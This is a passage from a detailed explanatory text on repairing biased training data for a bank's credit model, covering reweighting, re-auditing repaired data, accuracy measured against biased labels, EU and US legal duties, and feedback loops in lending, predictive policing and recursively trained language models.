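Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extend the theorem to any data distribution and any class of models. Their result requires the most accurate model on the unbiased data to be fair and robust, and the bias to satisfy certain conditions. This removes some of the simplifications, but the main difficulty remains, because the bank still has to know that the best model for data it has never seen would be fair.

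### Reweighting the records

The bank can also keep the labels unchanged and give some records more weight. A simple version in *Recovering from Biased Data* increases the weight of group 2's recorded approvals until approvals make up the same share of the weighted data in both groups. In the example above, each approval in group 2 would count three times. Strong applicants in group 2 would then have 300 weighted approvals against 150 refusals, and weak ones 75 against 225. A model that predicts the majority label would again approve the strong applicants and refuse the weak ones.

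However, the implied approval rates are 67% and 25% instead of the deserved 80% and 20%. This would matter if the bank used the model's probabilities to set interest rates or credit limits.

Jiang and Nachum find the weights by training a model, measuring how far its predictions violate the chosen fairness criterion, shifting weight towards approvals in the group that is behind, and training again. If the criterion is equal overall approval rates, all approvals in group 2 gain the same weight relative to refusals. Recovering the deserved rates in the example would take a factor of 6 for strong applicants and 2.25 for weak ones, so no single factor can recover both. The method assumes that bias multiplies everyone's odds of approval by the same amount, which was not true of the bank's officers.

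The reweighing method that did well on COMPAS chooses weights that make the label independent of group, without modeling the bias. In the original loan table, approvals in group 2 and refusals in group 1 would each count 1.39 times, and all other records 0.78 times. Both groups then have a weighted approval rate of 50%. But at each income level, group 2's rate is about 3.5 points higher than group 1's, so a re-audit with income admissible would find a small direct effect in the other direction.

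### Steering the data towards a fair distribution

Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, look for data on which fairness and accuracy do not conflict. They call a distribution ideal if the best model for it is exactly fair, however the user weighs the two kinds of error (in lending, making a bad loan and refusing a good one). They then search for the ideal distribution closest to the real one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

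The search is intractable in general, but it becomes manageable if the data follow a known shape. Suppose a bank predicts repayment from a single credit score, and the scores of repayers and defaulters in each group follow normal distributions. The distribution is then ideal for equal opportunity if and only if three things are the same in both groups:

- the distance between the average scores of repayers and defaulters, in standard deviations
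- the ratio of the repayers' standard deviation to the defaulters'
- the ratio of repayers to defaulters

Reweighing can achieve the third condition, and the new method also moves the scores. It does not require the two groups to have the same average score.

Suppose half of each group repays, and scores have a standard deviation of 50 points among both repayers and defaulters in each group. In group 1, repayers average 700 and defaulters 600. In group 2, the averages are 640 and 590, so the score separates repayers from defaulters less well. The most accurate cut-offs are 650 for group 1 and 615 for group 2, which approve 84% of group 1's repayers but only 69% of group 2's. Moving group 2's averages to 665 and 565 makes the distribution ideal. The most accurate cut-offs then approve 84% of repayers in both groups.

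Sharma and colleagues report that their adjustments improved fairness on artificial and real data without reducing accuracy, and sometimes increased it. They also applied the idea by shifting the internal representations of a language model that predicts people's occupations from short biographies.

The bank could not use the repaired scores in this example to treat new applicants more fairly. The best cut-off for group 2 is still 615, and new applicants have their original scores, so the model would still approve 69% of group 2's repayers. To approve the promised 84%, the bank would have to raise the scores of future repayers and lower those of future defaulters, which it could do only if it already knew who would repay. It would do better to look for information that predicts repayment in group 2 as well as the score does in group 1.

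## Checking the repaired data and the models trained on it

A model can discriminate even if the repaired table it was trained on meets its target exactly. The bank should therefore check the table first and then the model's predictions, and be somewhat skeptical of accuracy figures. It should also check whether the repair has harmed people or uses it was not designed for.

### Re-auditing the repaired data

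A re-audit with the original graph is mainly a test of the software. If the bank levels up the loan table and then measures the direct effect at fixed income, it will get zero, because it chose the new approval rates to make that effect zero. Any other result would point to a programming error, a repair that stopped early or an unlucky draw of generated records. A zero shows that the code worked as intended, but it isn't evidence that the bank chose the right goal for the repair.

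The earlier example of the unrecorded credit history shows the danger. After the bank turns 100 of group 2's refusals into approvals at random within each income level, the table passes the bank's own re-audit. A second auditor, who has the histories, compares people with the same income and the same length of history:

| Applicants | Share of group 2 | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved after repair |
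|---|---|---|---|
| High income, long history | 20% | 90% | 95% |
| High income, short history | 20% | 30% | 65% |
| Low income, long history | 10% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Low income, short history | 50% | 10% | 32.5% |

She now finds a direct effect of 20 points in favour of group 2 in the repaired data, even though the same data passed the first re-audit. She would have found no direct effect before the repair.

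A second causal graph is most useful if someone else draws it before seeing the repair and includes causes that the first graph left out. If the direct effect is near zero under both graphs, the bank has better evidence that the repair worked, although it would still miss a cause that both graphs leave out.

Testing the repair on an independent sample can reveal a different mistake, fitting the repair to chance patterns. The bank could work out its repair on half of the records and apply the same rule to the other half, approving half of group 2's refused high earners and a quarter of its refused low earners. With only 500 records, the margin of error would be about 8 points, so this test would reveal only large errors. Both halves also come from the same files and lack the same columns.

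An experiment avoids both problems. In an audit study, researchers send employers invented applications and assign the protected attribute at random, so any link between it and a hidden cause is due to chance. *The Illusion of Fairness*, by Sariola, Button and colleagues, reuses one such study of age discrimination, with about 40,000 résumés sent to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones. Because the groups were equally qualified by design, the callback rates should have been equal, so researchers can work out the size of the correction without a causal graph. A bank could do something similar by giving its officers copies of old files with the group entry changed at random. If the officers still favoured group 1 by about 20 points, the case for the repair would be strong.

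### Auditing predictions on untouched data

Next, the bank should train the model and test it on applications used in neither the repair nor the training, leaving every column unchanged. The model can still discriminate even if its training data passed every test, because new applicants' records are unrepaired and the model only approximates the data it learned from.

For fairness to carry over from repaired data to new applicants, Salimi and colleagues require the following, with income admissible and district inadmissible:

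P_new(group, district | income) = P_repaired(group, district | income)

Even after a repair by independent coupling, which preserves this distribution, the condition holds only if new applicants resemble the old ones. Opening a branch in the south could change who applies, and the condition might then fail. This would hardly matter if the model had learned the repaired rates perfectly, because it would treat everyone with the same income alike. But models make errors, and the people for whom the errors are largest can make up a larger share of the new applicants.

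Zhang and colleagues put a number on the model's contribution in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*. They count the whole total effect (TE) as discrimination. On the training records, the gap in predictions equals the gap in the labels plus a term for the model's errors:

TE(predictions) = TE(labels) + ε, where ε = (FP₁ − FN₁) − (FP₂ − FN₂)

FP₁ is the share of people in group 1 whom the model approves although their label is a refusal, and FN₁ is the share whom it refuses although their label is an approval. FP₂ and FN₂ are the corresponding shares for group 2.

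This explains the earlier example, in which a classifier trained on the pooled loan table approves every high earner and no low earner. In group 1, the classifier approves 16.8% of people despite a refusal label and refuses 11.2% despite an approval label. In group 2, these figures are reversed. The error term is therefore 5.6 − (−5.6) = 11.2 points, which raises the gap from 8.8 points in the labels to 20 in the predictions.

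For new applicants, sampling error adds to this. The bound is:

P(|TE(new)| ≤ |TE(labels) + ε| + t) ≥ 1 − δ(t), with δ(t) = 4|H|² × exp(−n₁n₂t² / n)

Here |H| is the number of rules the learning algorithm could have chosen, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and n is their sum. A similar formula covers algorithms with infinitely many possible rules. The bound is too loose to help a bank with 1,000 records. Even if the model uses only group and a two-valued income, which allows just 16 possible rules, t must be about 20 points for 95% confidence. Reducing t to 5 points would take about 16,000 applicants. Measuring the gap directly on 1,000 new applications is much more informative, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

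The theorem is more useful as a guide to choosing a repair, because it covers new applicants only if the repair changed nothing but labels. If a repair alters incomes or other inputs, the model is trained on one population and used on another. This is why the disparate impact remover's repair of the Adult dataset did not carry over to the predictions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on their artificial version of Adult, with a limit of 0.05. Massaging, which changes only labels, reduced the effect in the training data from 0.13 almost to zero. A decision tree trained on the repaired data still had an effect of 0.068 in its predictions with 500 training records and 0.061 with 10,000, so more data barely helped. When they also corrected the tree's errors, the effect fell to about 0.015. When they repaired the data with the disparate impact remover instead and again corrected the tree's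 errors, the effect was still 0.09 to 0.11, as mentioned earlier.

The correction for errors flips some predictions at random, with a probability that depends on the applicant's group. This works as a test of the theory, but few banks would want to explain it to a customer. Adjusting the model's cut-off or training it differently would be easier to defend.

The audit should use the output the bank will act on. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) compared fairness methods on US census data and measured how far each group's average prediction was from the overall average. When they predicted public health coverage without a fairness method, the largest gap was 4.6% of the overall average for the model's scores but 11% for its yes-or-no decisions.

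Comparing the repaired model with a much simpler one, trained without the disadvantaged group's data, is also useful. Ceccon and colleagues found that, even with weak label bias, leaving that group out could give a fairer model than including it with biased labels. In the loan table, a model trained only on group 1 learns the levelled-up approval rates of 80% and 40% without any label changes. This would be a poor choice if income predicted repayment differently in the two groups. But if an elaborate repair does no better than the simpler model on untouched data, the bank should question whether the repair was worth doing.

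### Accuracy against biased labels

Papers on the main repair methods usually measure accuracy as agreement with the original test labels. If those labels contain discrimination, a correct repair appears to reduce accuracy. For example, a model that reproduces the levelled-up label of every applicant in the loan table approves 100 people whom the bank refused, so it scores 90% against the old decisions. A model that copied the loan officers' decisions, including the discriminatory ones, would score 100%.

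Fairness measures that use the labels are misleading in the same way. Measured against the old decisions, the copying model makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds. The levelled-up model approves 100 of the 320 people in group 2 whom the bank refused, and none of those it refused in group 1. Those approvals count as errors, so the model fails equalized odds, with a gap of 31 percentage points between the groups' false positive rates.

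*No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2026) studied this distortion with real student records. The researchers chose datasets in which men and women had similar results, treated these datasets as representing a fair world, and added known biases. They then trained models on the biased versions and scored each model against both the biased and the original data. Biased labels distorted accuracy, equalized odds and an index of inequality between individuals. These labels did not affect the difference between the groups' rates of favourable predictions, or a measure of whether similar people receive similar predictions, because neither uses labels.

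People missing from the data distorted all five measures. For example, when weaker candidates from one group had stayed away, a model's predictions looked fairer than they were. Wrong labels therefore don't distort an audit of approval rates in the bank's predictions, but a clerk who discourages people from applying can.

Legast and colleagues found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the unbiased test data. This is partly because they chose fair worlds in which the groups' results were nearly equal, so a method that pushes predictions towards equality moves them closer to such a world. *How to be fair?* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that the trade-off is false, because researchers measure both fairness and accuracy on data they assume to be biased. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proves that there are always ideal distributions on which a model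 can be optimally fair and accurate at once. However, such a distribution is not necessarily one that unbiased loan officers would have produced.

Better evidence comes from a dataset with two sets of labels, which Lenders and Calders (2023) describe in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*. The fairer labels record whether students passed a course. The biased labels are predictions by human annotators, whom Lenders and Calders had primed in a way that produced bias against boys. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the annotators' labels for 856 students. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against those labels but more accurate when tested against the real results. The methods with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the biased labels did worse on the real results. A bank that chooses the repair that best matches its old decisions could therefore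 pick one of the worst.

In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) used the same student data to test a method that models how bias changes labels. Massaging and a method that adjusts decision thresholds appeared to do better than theirs on the annotators' labels but did worse on the real results. Their method needs an estimate of how often bias changes a label. In artificial data where that probability was 30%, accuracy was highest when they assumed the correct figure, and small errors in the assumption did little harm. The model cannot reliably learn this probability from biased labels alone, but a small sample with both biased and unbiased labels is enough to estimate it. The bank could get such a sample from the blind review of old applications suggested earlier, using part of it to estimate the bias and the rest to measure accuracy.

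A repair does not always improve accuracy on unbiased labels. In an experiment with artificial data in *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), a fair decision rule lost some utility as measured by biased labels, but its true utility was about the same as an unfair rule's, and it discriminated much less. In *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021), two fairness methods had smaller fairness violations than methods designed for noisy labels but predicted clean test labels less well. The paper attributes this to the fairness methods in effect flipping some people's labels in the wrong direction.

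The same thing can happen in the loan table. Suppose the levelled-up rates are right and the bank wrongly refused exactly 100 people in group 2. If it picks a total of 100 refused applicants to approve, choosing at random within each income level, it will on average find only 35 of the people it wrongly refused. The other 65 stay refused, and 65 people who did not deserve approval get it. The repaired table then has 130 wrong labels, compared with 100 before, although its approval rates are correct. The wrong labels don't affect a model that learns only the approval rate at each income level. A more flexible model that memorises individual cases could do worse, so accuracy against unbiased labels is a useful test of how the bank chose the 100 people.

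Sariola and colleagues' résumé data show how misleading the usual check can be. They applied a common repair, deleting older applicants without callbacks at random until both age groups had the same callback rate, and trained models on the rest. Then they measured false positives, meaning people whom a model would call back although their label is a refusal. The figures are the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones:

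| Data | Model | Original test labels | Corrected test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original discrimination | Random forest | −0.031 | 0.042 |
| Discrimination doubled | Random forest | −0.038 | 0.133 |
| Far more young Spanish speakers | Random forest | −0.08 | 0.145 |
| Far more young Spanish speakers | Neural network | −0.11 | 0.27 |

Every model seemed to favour older applicants when judged by the original labels, but favoured younger applicants when judged by the corrected ones. For the last two rows, Sariola and colleagues had resampled the data so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older applicants spoke Spanish, a skill employers valued.

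To correct the labels, the researchers estimated how much being young raised each person's chance of a callback, then reassigned callbacks from some younger applicants to older ones until the rates matched. When they also corrected the training data this way, the first gap fell to 0.017. This result is partly circular, because the same procedure produced both the training labels and the labels used for scoring.

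The corrected labels are also uncertain. Randomisation shows how large the correction should be, but the choice of whose labels to change depends on a random forest, and random forests predicted callbacks in these data only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.58). The published algorithm gives callbacks to the older applicants for whom age seemed to matter least, which looks like the reverse of what Sariola and colleagues intended and may be a misprint. The experiment is strong evidence that original labels can hide discrimination, but weaker evidence that this repair removes it.

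### Subgroups, implausible records and later uses

A repair that helps group 2 on average can miss some of its members or harm other people. Defrance and colleagues measured how readily a model recognised people with a positive label in each group, and how far this departed from the average. The largest departure was 2% when they split the population in two, 22% when they checked several protected attributes one at a time, and 31% when they checked combinations of them. Part of this rise is arithmetic, because the largest departure tends to be higher when there are more and smaller groups. Data repairs rarely met the strictest limits in these tests. One method that met them for the finer groupings reduced the AUC from 0.81 to 0.63.

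For a subgroup of 40 applicants, the margin of error on an approval rate is about 15 points. If a subgroup this small shows a large gap, the bank should read the applicants' files and correct the gap only if the files support the finding.

The bank should also list which applicants are worse off under the new rule. The repair that changes the fewest labels in the loan table cuts the approval rate of low earners in group 1 from 40% to 20%. A re-audit would not reveal this drop, because the direct effect is zero.

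Some repairs also create records that could not describe a real person. Zheng and colleagues warn that methods which focus on making columns independent can neglect the relationships within each record. An applicant might end up with a manager's income and a cleaner's job title. To check for this, the bank can compare the relationship between every pair of columns before and after the repair. If the repair changed only labels, the relationships among all the other columns should be unchanged. For generated data, the bank can train a classifier to tell repaired rows from original ones and have a loan officer read the rows it most confidently identifies as repaired.

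The promise that data need repairing only once holds at most for tasks that predict the same label with the same list of admissible attributes. A model that predicts income from the levelled-up loan table would still learn the income gap between the groups, because the repair did not change that gap.

Other uses of the repaired table would give wrong answers. The levelled-up table shows 600 approvals, but the bank made 500 loans. With the repayment figures used earlier, 66 borrowers defaulted, so the real default rate is 13.2%, but the table would give 11%. A regulator who audited the repaired table would also find no trace of the discrimination. The bank should label the file as training data for one purpose and keep it separate from its accounts and customer records.

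### What to record

The bank should keep the original decisions and put the repaired labels in a separate column. Anyone can then see which records changed, undo the repair if the missing credit histories turn up, or try a different repair. The bank should also record each version's date, the code that produced it and the seed of any random choice, because rerunning the code with a different seed would change different people's labels.

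The record should include the reasons for the repair as well as the files. It should list the causal graphs the bank considered, the admissible attributes and who chose them, the target approval rates, and the hidden causes that could overturn the finding. It should also report the checks that failed. If the bank tried five repairs and kept the one with the best re-audit, the record should include the other four, because the best of five results will make the repair look better than it is.

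### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of such systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. It does not prescribe a fairness measure or a repair method, so providers have to justify their own choices.

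Auditors need to know which groups people belong to, but EU data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health. Article 10 makes an exception where using such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also limit access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and record why it needed the data. Sex and age are not specially protected, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

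The provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the data's retention period ends. This conflicts with the advice to keep everything, because nobody can repeat an audit by ethnic origin after the bank deletes that column. Before it starts, the bank should agree with its lawyers on when a correction counts as complete. It should also check which version of the rules applies. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them and allowing more kinds of system to use sensitive data for correcting bias.

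In the United States, changing labels by group may itself be unlawful. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants because of race, sex, or certain other characteristics. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that using the results would have made it liable. US employment law also forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex.

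None of these rules was written with training labels in mind, and it is uncertain how courts would apply them. A critic could say that the bank changed a refusal to an approval because the applicant belonged to group 2. The bank could answer that the change took nothing from anyone, and that the finished model applies one rule to every new applicant without using their group. The bank could not give that answer if it used a method that adjusts each new applicant's figures according to group, so such methods are riskier. The bank's answer is also stronger if it can show that its officers did discriminate, so a US lender has a legal as well as a statistical reason to test the audit's finding thoroughly before changing any labels.

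## What happens when decisions produce the next round of data

Suppose the bank has levelled up its table, checked the result and trained a model on it. A year later it has records of 1,000 new applications from a similar mix of people and wants to train again. The repair changed the table but not the lending process, so the contents of the new records depend on who made the decisions.

If the loan officers made the new decisions and still work as before, the new records have the old 20-point direct effect. Adding them to the repaired table gives a combined direct effect of 10 points. After four years of adding such records, the effect is back up to 16 points.

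If the model made the decisions, its outputs become the labels that the next model learns from. Mistakes can grow in this feedback loop. The classifier that turned the pooled rates into approval for every high earner and no low earner would carry its 20-point gap into the new records, and later models trained on those records would learn the same rule. A model that approved a random 72% of high earners and 28% of low earners would leave the rates roughly unchanged. Taori and Hashimoto, in *Data Feedback Loops*, found more generally that how much bias grows is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

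The classifier also determines which repayments the bank sees. Because the bank lends to no low earners, next year's data will contain no evidence on whether they repay, so the bank cannot use it to discover that the rule was wrong.

### An urn model of predictive policing

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed such a loop mathematically for software that tells police where to patrol. In their simplest model, one officer visits one of two areas, A or B, each day. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each recorded crime in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and goes to the area its colour represents. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. The model assumes, in the police's favour, that she finds crime at its true rate wherever she goes.

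Suppose both areas have a crime on 10% of days, but the records start with 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Over the next 100 days, the officer will on average visit A 90 times and find 9 crimes, and visit B 10 times and find one. The records now show 99 crimes in A and 11 in B, so A still gets 90% of the patrols. The new data seem to confirm that A has nine times as much crime.

In the long run, the share of patrols going to A settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With counts of 90 and 10, this value has a 95% chance of falling between about 84% and 95%. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and the first few days largely determine the outcome. The officer does not learn in either case that the areas are the same.

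When crime rates differ, the imbalance grows. If the crime rate is 10% in area A and 11% in area B, B's share of patrols tends to 100%, although allocating them in proportion to crime would give B 52%. This is a theorem about the limit, and convergence can be very slow. If both areas start with 50 records and each day adds the average number of records, B's share reaches 60% only after about 7,200 recorded crimes, which would take one officer more than 180 years. Convergence is faster if the crime rates differ more or old records expire.

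### Correcting each record for its chance of being observed

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incoming records as a remedy. The police would drop the record of each crime they discover in an area with a probability of 90% if 90% of patrols go there, and 10% if 10% do. A related method keeps every record but divides its weight by the area's share of patrols. Survey statisticians use the same weighting when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

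For the example with equal crime rates, the first 100 days then look like this on average:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Days patrolled | 90 | 10 |
| Crimes discovered | 9 | 1 |
| Added to the records without correction | 9 | 1 |
| Added after discarding | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Added after weighting | 10 | 10 |

Both corrections add equal amounts for the two areas, so the shares move towards 50%. If B's crime rate were 11%, they would move towards 48% and 52%. Discarding throws away most of the evidence, so in this example it takes about 20 years to bring A's share down from 90% to 60%, while weighting takes about four.

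Ensign and colleagues also simulated the urn with figures from two areas of Oakland, California. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609 and a randomly chosen area had 7, but estimates of drug use implied 3.69 incidents a day in the first and 2.36 in the second. The first area had 87 times as many police records but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug crime. If patrols were divided in proportion to that estimated crime, it would get 61% of them. Without a correction, the simulation eventually sent every patrol there, and with the correction it sent close to 61%.

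Crimes that residents report do not depend on where the police go, so they weaken the loop but do not remove it. If reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland area 66% of patrols in the long run, which is still 5 percentage points too many.

The correction needs no access to the software's inner workings. When the researchers filtered the data going into PredPol, a commercial system, its simulated allocations varied around the right level. Without the filter, the allocations fluctuated wildly from one run to the next. The incident records in these experiments were real, but the patrols and discoveries were simulated. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) cautions that the correction is only as good as its simple model of how crime, policing and arrests are related. It adds that these systems are generally proprietary, so it is unclear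 whether any in use are trained on arrest data. The correction also accounts only for where officers go. If officers stop people of one race more readily once they arrive, the discoveries no longer follow the true crime rate, and Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might then fail.

A bank can use the same weighting for repayment records. In the loan table, the bank approved 20% of group 2's low earners, so each of those 60 borrowers would count five times, and each of group 1's 240 approved high earners would count 1.25 times. The 500 borrowers then represent all 1,000 applicants. Like predicting the missing repayments from similar borrowers, this works only if the officers used no other relevant information. It fails if a classifier approves no low earners, because there are no low-earning borrowers to weight, and the bank then needs to make some loans at random. This weighting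 also can't repair decision labels, because the bank already sees all of its own decisions and the problem is discrimination in the decisions themselves.

### Tier Balancing: decisions that change people's circumstances

In the urn model, patrols change the records but not the amount of crime. Loans, however, can change the borrowers themselves. In *Tier Balancing*, Tang and colleagues model this effect using the applicant's hidden socio-economic position, which they call the tier (H).

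In each round t, the graph has these arrows:

- The tier and the protected attribute influence the recorded features, such as income, and whether the person would repay a loan.
- The bank bases its decision on the protected attribute, the features and any repayment record.
- The decision determines whether the next repayment record exists.
- The tier, the decision and the ability to repay together determine the tier in round t + 1.

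Income is an effect of the tier here, so rewriting the income column does nothing for anyone's ability to repay.

The tier lies between 0 and 1 and equals the person's chance of repaying. It changes according to this rule:

H(t+1) = min{1, H(t) × [1 + α_D(2D − 1) + α_Y(2Y − 1)]}

D is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Y is 1 if the person would repay and 0 otherwise, and it affects the tier even if the bank refuses the loan. The constants α_D and α_Y, each below one half, set how much D and Y change the tier. If both constants are 0.1, the tier rises by 20% for someone who would repay and gets the loan, and falls by 20% for someone who would not repay and is refused. In the other two cases it stays the same.

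The formal goal is for the tier to be statistically independent of the protected attribute after K rounds of decisions. One round is generally not enough. For example, if a person's tier would be 0.60 in group 1 and 0.45 in group 2, then after one round the first figure can be 0.72, 0.60 or 0.48, and the second can be 0.54, 0.45 or 0.36. The lists share no value, so no decision can make the two equal. A starting ratio of exactly 1.2 would make this possible, but everyone in the population would need a ratio that allowed it. The other exceptions in the proof are just as artificial. In one, everybody would repay and the bank lends to only one group.

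Since one round cannot reach the goal, Tang and colleagues ask whether it can bring the goal closer. They measure the average absolute difference between the tier each person would have in one group and the tier they would have in the other. Under their assumptions, a perfect predictor, which approves exactly the people who would repay, increases this difference. For example, if everyone starts at 0.60 in one group and 0.40 in the other, and both constants are 0.1, the average tiers become 0.624 and 0.384, so the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.24. This happens because more people in the better-off group repay, and each of them gains both from the loan and from being able to repay it.

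A counterfactually fair predictor, which would make the same decision about a person in either group, can narrow the gap under three conditions:

- Repayment has no effect on the tier (α_Y = 0).
- Among people whose repayment would depend on their group, the bank approves fewer than 27/8, or about 3.4, times as many as it refuses.
- The effect of the decision, α_D, is large enough. The more approvals there are for each refusal, the larger it has to be.

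The first condition is implausible for lending, and the second shows a weakness in the measure. When repayment has no effect, a refusal multiplies both of a person's possible tiers by the same number below 1, which brings them closer together. With α_D at 0.2, refusing someone with possible tiers of 0.60 and 0.40 lowers them to 0.48 and 0.32 and shrinks the gap from 0.20 to 0.16. An approval widens the gap unless a tier reaches the maximum of 1. A bank that refused everybody would therefore improve on this measure while leaving everybody worse off. Anyone who adopts the goal should track the average tier in each group as well as the difference.

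The paper's simulations show that a smaller gap between the groups in one year is weak evidence of lasting progress. They used real credit scores from 2003 as the starting tiers and retrained a counterfactually fair predictor each round. The gap shrank until about round 12 and then grew again. Only the starting scores were real, and later changes followed the assumed formula. The paper doesn't give an algorithm for finding a sequence of decisions that reaches the goal, and leaves that to future work.

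### A fairness rule that lowers a group's credit scores

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies how a single round of lending changes a group's average credit score. A borrower's score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults. Lending to a group's safest applicants therefore raises its average score, but extending loans to too many riskier applicants lowers it because more of them default.

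Suppose a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 100. A loan then raises her expected score if her chance of repaying is above 67%. The bank earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default, so it makes money only above 80%. There are 900 applicants in a large group, of whom 60% are safe (a 90% chance of repaying) and the rest risky (50%). In a small group of 100, only 20% are safe. The bank chooses the most profitable policy that each rule allows:

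| Rule | Small group approved | Average change in the small group's scores |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 20% | +7 points |
| Equal approval rates | 60% | −3 points |
| Equal approval rates among people who would repay | 69% | −5 points |

Without a fairness rule, the bank lends only to safe applicants. To equalise approval rates, it could cut the large group's rate to 20%, but it loses less money by raising the small group's rate to 60%. It then lends to 40 risky applicants, half of whom default.

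The harm depends on two conditions that hold in this example. Lending to the small group at the large group's most profitable rate must lower the small group's average score. The small group must also be small enough, here less than a quarter of all applicants, that the bank would rather make those loans than give up good ones elsewhere. Liu and colleagues prove that equal approval rates then cause a decline, and they prove a similar result for the third rule, equal opportunity. Neither rule is always safer. If the two groups' score distributions have the same shape and differ only in their average, equal opportunity can avoid harm that equal approval rates would cause. In other cases, it can make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule at all.

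Profit-seeking alone never lowers the disadvantaged group's average score in this model, because the model assumes that the bank needs better odds of repayment than the borrower does to gain from a loan. It also assumes that a refusal doesn't change the applicant's score. Fairness rules look better if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, since it then lends too little to begin with. They can also help people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying, who would gain on average from loans the bank would rather not make.

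These results are theoretical, though the paper reports that simulations on the same 2003 credit scores were in line with them. They do not show that levelling up the loan table would be harmful. A model trained on the levelled-up labels would approve about 100 more people in group 2, and with the figures above, their average score would rise if more than two-thirds of them repaid. Officers who held group 2 to a stricter standard may well have refused many people who would have repaid, but the bank cannot know this without making trial loans.

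Later methods try to account for such effects directly. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) starts from a measure of how an earlier model's decisions affected people and trains the new model under limits on that effect. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes other methods that estimate the delayed impact from data collected after deployment and use it as a reward when choosing the next decisions. A bank using either approach would have to track its applicants' scores for some time after each decision.

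### Training repeatedly on a model's output

Some of the repairs described earlier replace real records with generated ones. If the bank trained next year's generator on this year's output, the generator's errors could build up. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) describes how a model's mistakes and biases become part of what later models treat as the truth when they train on its output. The paper also considers curating the batches of data from which each new model learns, to counter this effect. In the loan example, this could mean drawing the same proportion of approvals from both groups at each income level. To set that proportion, the bank would again have to choose between levelling up, levelling down and pooling.

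In the most detailed recent experiment on text, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 real biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies, trained on those, and repeated this for five rounds. In the recursive regime, they kept training the same model on its own latest output. In the iterative regime, they restarted each round's training from an earlier model and carried over only the text from the previous round. The model wrote the new biographies either by continuing the opening words of a real one or by following three real examples.

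After each round, the model had to choose the right profession for real biographies from two options. The fairness gap summarises how differently it recognised men and women in the same profession, in percentage points:

| Training data | Gap at the start | Highest gap in five rounds | Gap after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, continued openings | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Recursive, three examples | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
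| Iterative, continued openings | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Iterative, three examples | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

A model that kept training on the real biographies stayed between 11 and 13, so the increase seems to come from the generated text. Much of the increase came from strengthening existing associations. With continued openings in the recursive regime, the gap in recognising female nurses better than male nurses grew from 9 points to 43, and the gap in recognising male professors better than female professors grew from 22 to 31.

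Proskurina and colleagues conclude that the recursive regime is worse, but the table supports this only for continued openings. With three examples, the recursive model's gap ended almost where it began. By then its accuracy had fallen from 80% to 72%, and it scored 25% on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, about what guessing would give. Its gap may have narrowed partly because it had become worse at the task for everyone. The gaps also fluctuated by several points between rounds, so small differences between regimes mean little.

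The paper's warning about monitoring is better supported. Fairness worsened in the first round of every regime, while the other scores barely changed. One standard measure, how well the model predicts its training text, improved, which is unsurprising because the model had generated that text. A bank that monitored only such scores would miss the decline in fairness. These results come from one small model and one English dataset, and tables of loan records may behave differently.

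### Simulating the loop, and testing it on real users

Before using a model, the bank can simulate several years of its decisions. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this. The user describes the possible designs of the system, the fairness measure, and how decisions might change the population, with a range of values for anything uncertain. The tool runs many random simulations of each combination, then fits a regression to find which choices and unknowns most affect long-run unfairness. The user does not need an exact model of the world, because the aim is to learn which assumptions deserve attention.

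In a policing example, an index of how unevenly the software treated districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5% on average. The share of crimes that police discovered outside the predicted hotspots was by far the most influential factor, which fits the urn model. The larger this share, the smaller the increase in unfairness.

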